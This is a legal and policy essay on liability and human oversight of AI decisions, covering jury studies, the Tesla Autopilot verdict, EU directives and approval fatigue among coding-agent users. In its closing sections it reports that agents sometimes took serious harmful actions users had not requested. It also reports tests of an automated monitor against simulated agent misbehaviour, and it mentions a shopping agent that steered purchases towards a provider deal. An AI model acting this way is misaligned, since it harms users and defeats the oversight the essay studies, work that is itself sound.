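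In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with Americans, Germans and German doctors. The doctors' views matter because German courts usually rely on an independent medical expert, not a lay jury. In all three groups, rejecting advice to give standard care lowered the score, but accepting or rejecting unusual advice made no meaningful difference. The German doctors gave 6.03 for following standard advice and 5.31 for rejecting it.

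Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points in the 2020 study to 0.7 in 2023. Tobia and colleagues had predicted it would grow as AI became more common. The two studies recruited people differently, so opinion may not have changed, but the fall is a reason not to treat the 2020 figures as settled.

Results in radiology are stronger. In a study published in June 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people malpractice cases about radiologists who had missed an abnormality on a scan. Participants blamed the radiologist more when an AI system had found it. Bernstein said such a miss "could be worse for them" than missing something without any AI (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

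Members of the same team then tested whether a radiologist could reduce this blame by working differently. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found a breach of the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

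### The pressure to agree

Together, these studies suggest that jurors tend to blame a doctor who overrules an AI system that was right, but tend to be understanding if she follows one that was wrong. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that "the cost of disagreeing with [the AI] is too high". A radiologist who suspects a false alarm may order another scan to protect herself, which puts the patient through the anxiety and discomfort of further tests.

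This pressure is useful when the AI is more accurate than the doctor, as CORA was in the dermatology experiment. But the doctors in that experiment already gave up some correct answers when CORA disagreed. Liability would give doctors another reason to do so, and it would do the most harm when a doctor has noticed something specific that the AI missed.

Mock jurors also know how the case ended, but Hand's test depends on what a careful person could have known beforehand, when the AI's warning might have been one of many false alarms. According to Penn State, the same researchers found earlier that participants blamed the radiologist less when they knew the AI's error rate. Knowing the error rate brings jurors closer to Hand's calculation, so courts should let them hear it.

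The second reading is harder to judge. The patient in the experiment suffered the same injury either way, so a hospital might adopt double reading mainly because it looks careful. Double reading does have a purpose, since a radiologist who forms her own opinion first can compare it with the AI's. But it takes time on every scan, and by Hand's test it is worth that time only if it catches enough additional errors.

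All of this evidence concerns people's opinions of hypothetical doctors. The participants heard no witnesses and did not deliberate together. The experiments also did not measure whether fear of a lawsuit makes real doctors defer more.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over the system, while the people who designed it escape. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Elish called that operator a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which is built to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside.

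A bank employee who approves an assistant's loan decisions could easily be held liable for errors she did not cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that a supervisor who approves the last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the component that caused the error is not. This is unfair to the supervisor and prevents few losses. She may spend a lot of time checking decisions and catch only a small share of the errors, while the designer could have removed many of them cheaply but has no reason to.

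An experiment from November 2026 shows how blame can move in this direction. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm. At first, participants could assign some of the fault to the AI system itself, and 36% of those who passed an attention check did so at least once. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system.

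In one case, an editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaked it. One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. When the AI was no longer an option, the participant raised the author's share to 25% and the editor's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the victim or the user. Part of this is arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers.

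The participants all had university degrees and worked alone online, so a real jury might behave differently. But even a small shift in blame can matter a great deal, because in some American states an injured person who bears any fault recovers nothing, and in others the claim fails at 50% fault. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who are careless with generative AI, which would let the victim collect the full award from any one of them. This would help when blame has shifted to a user who cannot pay, but not when it has shifted to the victim.

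### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In a Florida case, a jury divided fault between a user and a company. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. She died, and he was severely injured.

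In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict.

McGee isn't a good example of a moral crumple zone, because he could have kept his eyes on the road. The jury still held Tesla liable despite his inattention. Drivers often look away, and a carmaker can design for that. Most of Tesla's incentive to do so comes from the punitive damages, which make up more than four fifths of the award.

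Those damages may be overturned or reduced on appeal. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the federal appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would be about $128 million. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has also sided with Tesla. Its page *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and objects to a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Hand rejected a similar defence from the tug owners, though his decision does not bind the appeals court in a case under Florida law.

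### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's approach is closer to Calabresi's. Its Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. As Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains, injured people must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused their loss, but not that the producer acted unreasonably. The directive expressly covers software and AI systems, including those not part of a physical device.

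Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is another benchmark person, but here courts use it to judge the product. The recitals refer to what the public at large may expect, so a particular user's unusual expertise or wariness does not help the provider. Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use. According to the recitals, this can include mistakes people make through lack of concentration, and warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A provider will therefore find it hard to argue that its assistant was safe as long as everybody checked the answers.

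Article 13 of the directive allows a court to reduce or remove the producer's liability if the injured person was also at fault. The recitals give the example of someone who carelessly failed to install an update. If somebody else was at fault, the producer still owes the injured person full compensation. In a European case like *Benavides*, a carmaker whose defective system contributed to the crash could not reduce what it owed the bystanders by blaming the driver. It could only try to recover part of the money from him afterwards. When several businesses are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable.

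The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help Ana, who lost only the price of a ticket. It does cover the kind of harm suffered by the man who took too much medicine, but the provider may argue that his complaint is about information, which the recitals say is not a product. Even if a court accepts that the assistant itself was defective, his failure to read the packet could reduce his damages. By Hand's test, it probably should if the maximum dose was printed on the front, because he could have read it in a few seconds and the harm he risked was serious.

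## Rules that depend on an attentive human reviewer

Lawmakers often respond to the risk of AI mistakes by requiring someone to check the output or giving users the chance to check. Such rules prevent losses only if the reviewer notices the mistakes, and in many of the experiments people missed most of them. The EU's AI Act and data protection law both provide for a human reviewer, like the bank employee who approves an assistant's loan decisions. The Digital Fairness Act would add a rule for people like Ana.

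### The overseer in the EU AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that assesses people's creditworthiness, so the bank employee's assistant would normally count. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

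Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system (the deployer, here the bank) must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need.

The imagined overseer is therefore a trained employee who knows she may trust the software too much, looks for faults and has the power to refuse. An employer can give her training and authority, but it cannot ensure in the same way that she stays alert. Even the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial followed planted errors. Neither article sets a share of errors she must catch or limits how many files she handles in a day. If the bank allows her ninety seconds per application, she has no time to find a reason to use her authority to overrule the assistant. A regulator could give the vague phrase "necessary support" some practical use by treating this lack of time as a failure to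 provide it.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Two reviewers who each catch 30% of errors would together catch 51% if their misses were unrelated. But they are likely to miss many of the same errors, because a false match that looks right to one will often look right to the other.

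These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU finalised this year, postponed them. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) lists the revised timetable among the third quarter's main changes. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. No court has therefore had to decide what effective oversight means.

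Neither article helps Ana or the man with the medicine. Ordinary shopping agents are not on the high-risk list, and someone who uses AI privately does not count as a deployer under the Act.

### Meaningful involvement in data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given humans a role in some automated decisions since 2018. Under Article 22, people have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A refused loan is the standard example. When a company relies on a contract or on the person's consent to make such a decision, it must let that person ask for human intervention.

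The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a reviewer, since the article doesn't cover decisions that a person really makes. European regulators foresaw that some reviewers would have no real influence. In their 2018 guidance, they said that oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

Courts have applied this idea fairly strictly. Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers for suspected fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by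 having an employee approve whatever the score implies.

These rulings depend on what reviewers do as well as on their training and job titles, but it is hard to prove whether a reviewer paid attention. If the bank employee agrees with the software in 99 cases out of 100, she may be signing without looking, or the software may be right 99% of the time. A court would learn more from the cases in which the software was wrong, and from how long she spent on them.

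The UK changed its version of the rule with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations may generally make such decisions unless the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person, let them comment on and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

This moves much of the human work from before the decision to after it. A reviewer who handles complaints reads fewer files, each with somebody's explanation of what went wrong, so she should find it easier to concentrate than a colleague who signs two hundred approvals a day. But applicants who don't suspect a mistake will not complain, so mistakes that nobody notices go uncorrected.

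### What the Digital Fairness Act would let users choose

The European Commission's proposal for a Digital Fairness Act would give consumers a choice about checking. Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can act and make decisions with legal effects for its user, including concluding contracts, without needing a human to intervene. The software doesn't have to be AI. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, cites the law firm Bristows's view that the definition could cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules. The definition also covers software whose user approves every purchase, as long as the software could buy without her approval.

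Article 26 would apply to any trader that offers such a system to consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that this covers both a shop's own assistant and an independent agent that buys from many shops, but not financial services. The trader would have to provide clear tools for setting up the agent. The European Law Institute's *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* had included this idea among its principles.

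When a consumer first used the agent, she would have to choose how much to confirm:

- every contract the agent proposes;
- only contracts that meet criteria she sets, such as those above a maximum price;
- no contracts, in which case the agent buys on its own.

The trader would send her confirmation of her choice in a form she can keep, such as an email, and she could change that choice at any time. Before asking for her consent, the agent would always have to show her the key information about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity.

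Under Article 26(4)(b), an agent must disclose any conflict of interest its provider has, including payment for proposing a contract, and get the user's confirmation, even if she chose to confirm nothing. The agent that chose the $450 item because of its provider's deal could not have bought it without disclosing the deal and getting her confirmation. Legal 500 points out that an agent funded by subscriptions could act alone, while one funded by commissions would have to stop and ask each time. This gives providers a commercial reason to avoid conflicts, which matters more than the disclosure itself if users approve requests without reading them.

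Article 27 would ease the duties to provide information when both sides of a transaction are automated. Leaving out notices that software doesn't need is efficient, but the change would make consumers depend more on the quality of their agents, as Busch warned, especially if they had also chosen not to confirm anything.

A trader that breached these articles would commit an unfair commercial practice, with no need to examine its effect on consumers. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. The rules would apply a year after the act enters into force, and the whole act should be binding by 2030 at the latest, according to the timetable in Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues' *Digitalregeln* (2026).

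The proposal assumes that users can decide, before an agent has bought anything for them, how closely to watch it. Most people will know least about an agent on the day they install it. They can change the setting later, but if they were asked about it after, say, twenty purchases, they would have some experience to base their choice on.

### Whether choosing no confirmation is careless

If Ana had chosen to confirm nothing, her provider would argue that it had offered her a chance to see every fare and that she had declined it in writing. Legal 500 reports that the recitals state that using an agent, even a fully autonomous one, does not waive consumer rights. This protects her rights against the seller, such as the right to a refund for faulty goods, but it doesn't settle whether a national court could reduce her damages against the provider for contributory negligence.

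Choosing an option that the law requires the provider to offer should not in itself count as careless. By Hand's test, it would often be sensible. In the invented example, a two-euro check was not worth an average user's time for a purchase of 400 euros, and many things people buy online cost far less. The choice is harder to defend if the agent can spend 4,000 euros at a time and the user set no limit, because the middle option would have let her confirm only the expensive purchases.

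A user who chooses to confirm everything could end up worse off than one who confirms nothing and so can't be blamed for failing to read a screen. If she approves a hundred purchases with hardly a glance, the provider has a hundred records of her consent, and she will struggle to argue that she didn't know what the agent was buying. A court that gave great weight to the click would penalise her for trying to keep control. It should instead ask whether the screen showed the mistake clearly enough for an ordinary user to notice it. A screen with only the price and the airline's name would not have helped Ana, because the fare was within her limit and she had no objection to the airline.

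### Who bears the agent's error

The duties in Article 26 that Legal 500 and Dolejš describe concern settings, information, records and conflicts of interest. None of them assigns the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing by mistake. If Ana had chosen to confirm every contract and the agent paid without her confirmation, the provider would struggle to explain how it complied with Article 26. If the agent properly requested confirmation but misread the fare page, or was allowed to buy without confirmation, she would have to rely on ordinary contract law.

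That law may help her against the airline as well as the provider. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, explains that under most European civil codes a representative binds the person they act for only within the authority that person gave. Software cannot itself be a representative, but Rida would apply the same limit to it. A purchase that contradicts the user's clear instructions would then not bind her, and she would turn to the provider for any remaining loss. Rida also writes that "the benchmark remains human" and rejects holding the user to a higher standard because she has an assistant.

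The exception is apparent authority, which protects a seller who reasonably believed that the representative had permission. Ana's agent gave the airline her name and card, and the airline could not see that she had typed "refundable", so she would probably still have to pay for the ticket.

An American ruling shows a similar tension. Three months before the Commission's proposal, a federal appeals court held, on the record before it, that a user who directs Perplexity's shopping agent Comet is the person who accesses Amazon's systems under the federal hacking statute. This helped users by undermining Amazon's case for keeping the agent out. But if the agent's visit to a shop counts as the user's own, a seller will argue that the agent's purchase does too.

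### What people do with requests for approval

Domínguez de Olazábal worried that people would treat the proposal's settings for addictive design like cookie banners and click through them without reading. They could do the same with requests to confirm purchases. There is little data on this from shopping agents so far, but coding agents have been asking users for permission for some time.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for the user's approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports the company's earlier figure that users approved 93% of the requests. By August 2026 users were approving 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default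 in Claude Code* (2026).

Most of the requests were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one ordinary request with a command that looked clearly dangerous but did nothing if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after fifty or more requests.

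Anthropic also tested the same commands on auto mode, an automated check that blocks risky actions without asking the user about each one. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers stopped only six of the 116 it let through, so adding a human reviewer would have barely improved on the software alone.

Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when it can run for hours without interruption. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, and developers might be more careful with their employer's database. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

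By June 2026 almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a standing permission for some kind of command, so they no longer answered individual requests for it. Anthropic found that most of these permissions let the agent run almost anything, for example by allowing any Python program. The middle option in the Digital Fairness Act has the same weakness. A consumer who tells her agent to buy travel under 400 euros without asking may not realise that she has also approved non-refundable fares.

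Experienced users also supervise agents differently from beginners. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong instead of approving every step.

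A court that treated turning off approvals as careless would condemn a common habit among the people who know the tool best. The habit may still be unreasonable, since a whole trade can be careless. An employer that wants proof of careful work should look at when its staff intervene and give little weight to how often they click "approve".

### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of algorithms in government, thinks many oversight rules do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies from around the world. Some banned decisions made solely by software, while others required officials to keep their discretion or to have meaningful input. Green compared what these policies expected of people with the research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to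 provide the oversight expected of them.

More importantly, he argues that an agency that wants to use a faulty or contentious algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the official who has the final say. The oversight rule makes the system look safe without making it safer. When the system fails, the agency and the supplier can blame the official, who becomes the "moral crumple zone". The rule can thus help an agency adopt a system that the public would otherwise have rejected.

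Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that using one is appropriate at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could not adopt the system without democratic approval.

Some defenders of human oversight answer that catching errors is only one of its purposes. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), list several others, such as treating the affected person with dignity, slowing a process down and making somebody accountable. An applicant whom the bank turns down may want to explain an unusual income to a person, even if people are on average no more accurate than the software. This is a good reason to let applicants reach a person, but it doesn't require an employee to approve every file. Green's complaint also still applies when an agency promises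 that its staff will catch mistakes.

A better reply relies on the word "effectively" in Article 14 of the AI Act. If overseers miss most of a system's serious errors, people are not overseeing it effectively, and the provider has broken the law by selling it. On this reading, the rule keeps out the systems Green worries about, because appointing a reviewer is not enough to comply.

The reply is right in principle, but it depends on someone testing the reviewers. The Act doesn't expressly require providers or deployers to measure how many errors reviewers catch, and providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit-scoring systems, assess their own compliance. Unless regulators ask for those measurements, a bank could satisfy an inspector with a training certificate and a job description. If regulators do ask, Article 14 comes close to the first stage of Green's own proposal.

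According to Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers CMA guidance*, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority expects businesses to monitor their AI agents, test their outputs and intervene when the agents behave incorrectly. The authority will not accept an agent's autonomy or complexity as a mitigating factor. The guidance isn't binding, but it assigns supervision to the company, which can see thousands of transactions, rather than to a shopper who sees one.

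### Asking less often

The obvious way to save reviewers' attention is to ask for it only when a step is expensive or difficult to undo. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting a task, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must have been changes of mind rather than caught mistakes, but the difference suggests that people read a plan more carefully than one command in a long series. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer called Kai uses auto mode for all his coding and runs three or four sessions at once, but when the agent reviews other people's code on his behalf, he goes back to checking each item before it goes out.

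Neither example is a controlled test, and selective review is inherently difficult because something has to decide which steps are important. Ana's ticket cost only 400 euros but she could not return it, so a rule about irreversible purchases should have stopped the agent. If the agent had misread the fare as refundable, however, it would not have asked. The trigger for review should depend on something the agent cannot misread so easily, such as the price or the type of seller, or on a separate program that reads the page independently.

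Spending limits need no attention after the user has set them. A card with a monthly limit of 500 euros caps what an agent can spend, however badly the agent behaves, but no field study seems to have measured how much such limits reduce losses overall. They also don't prevent every commitment. Heyneman's agent agreed to the Davos sponsorship without paying anything, so a limit on his card would not have stopped it.

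Rida describes a tool that could close this gap. The EU's digital identity wallet can carry an electronic statement that an agent may, for example, spend up to 100 euros on someone's behalf, and a seller can verify it online. A seller that could have checked the limit would struggle to claim that the agent appeared to have more authority. If the statement could also limit the agent to refundable fares, Ana might not owe the airline anything. The tool would help only if sellers checked the statements, and the system is still being introduced.

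Cancellation periods leave the agent free to act and give the user time to undo the result. EU law gives Ana no such period for a flight, but an American rule generally lets passengers who book at least a week before departure cancel within 24 hours without a penalty, or hold the fare for that long. Jeff Sovern, an American law professor, surveyed businesses that have to offer a cooling-off period and reported in 2014 that customers rarely cancelled, though some were doubtless happy with what they had bought. A cancellation period protects only people who discover the mistake in time, so it would work better if users also received a message explaining how the purchase differed from the instruction.

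### Testing the reviewers

When a job requires somebody to check a long series of outputs, the employer can plant errors among them. Airports have done this for years with software that inserts the image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real suitcase, then notifies the screener that it was a test.

Psychologists have a good explanation of why this might help. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. In later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced the misses that followed.

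The bank could do the same. If its assistant is wrong in 0.5% of files, the employee sees an error once in 200 files. If the bank plants errors in another 2%, she sees one in every 40. Over 10,000 files, she would see 200 planted errors, and if she caught 60, the bank would know that her catch rate was about 30%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the figure will be misleading, and the bank must remove them all before they affect applicants. They also take up her time. Nobody seems to have published a trial of the method with people who review the output of language models, so the evidence comes from people checking pictures and luggage.

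Measuring reviewers' performance may improve it even without planted errors. Kahi and colleagues (2013) studied an American veterans' hospital that began sending its doctors a quarterly report card on their colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma rose from about 45% to 54%. The study had only a handful of doctors and no comparison group, so something else may have contributed. The doctors were also looking for growths rather than software errors, although the two tasks have much in common.

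These figures matter to the law mainly because an employer can use them to check whether its safeguard works. A bank that knows its reviewers catch 30% of errors can no longer tell a court that human oversight made the system safe. If all of an employee's colleagues score about the same as she does, the bank also has more reason to blame the workload than her. Because the results are inconvenient, some employers will prefer not to measure how many errors their reviewers catch, and regulators would have to require it.

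### Letting software check first

Auto mode is the best-tested example of an automated check that comes before a human one. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested whether it caught simulated misbehaviour by a coding agent. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The test cases were deliberately difficult, so neither figure is an error rate for ordinary work. Anthropic's comparison with human testers also leaves out how often auto mode blocks something harmless, which is the main drawback of a stricter check.

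The equivalent for Ana would be a second program that reads the airline's own wording before payment and compares it with her instructions. "Refundable" and "non-refundable" are easy to tell apart, and the provider could run the check on every purchase without taking the user's time. The second program should not rely on the first one's summary, or it will repeat the mistake, as the person with the wrong pizza order did after trusting the agent's log. Two programs built on the same model may also miss the same errors, as two human reviewers looking at the same face may.

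An automated check also changes the human's job. With Claude Code's auto mode, the user gets fewer requests for approval, and they come when there is a particular reason for concern. Claude Code goes back to asking her after auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. Anthropic has not published a test of whether people judge these requests any better. It still advises developers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, because the software can also miss things.
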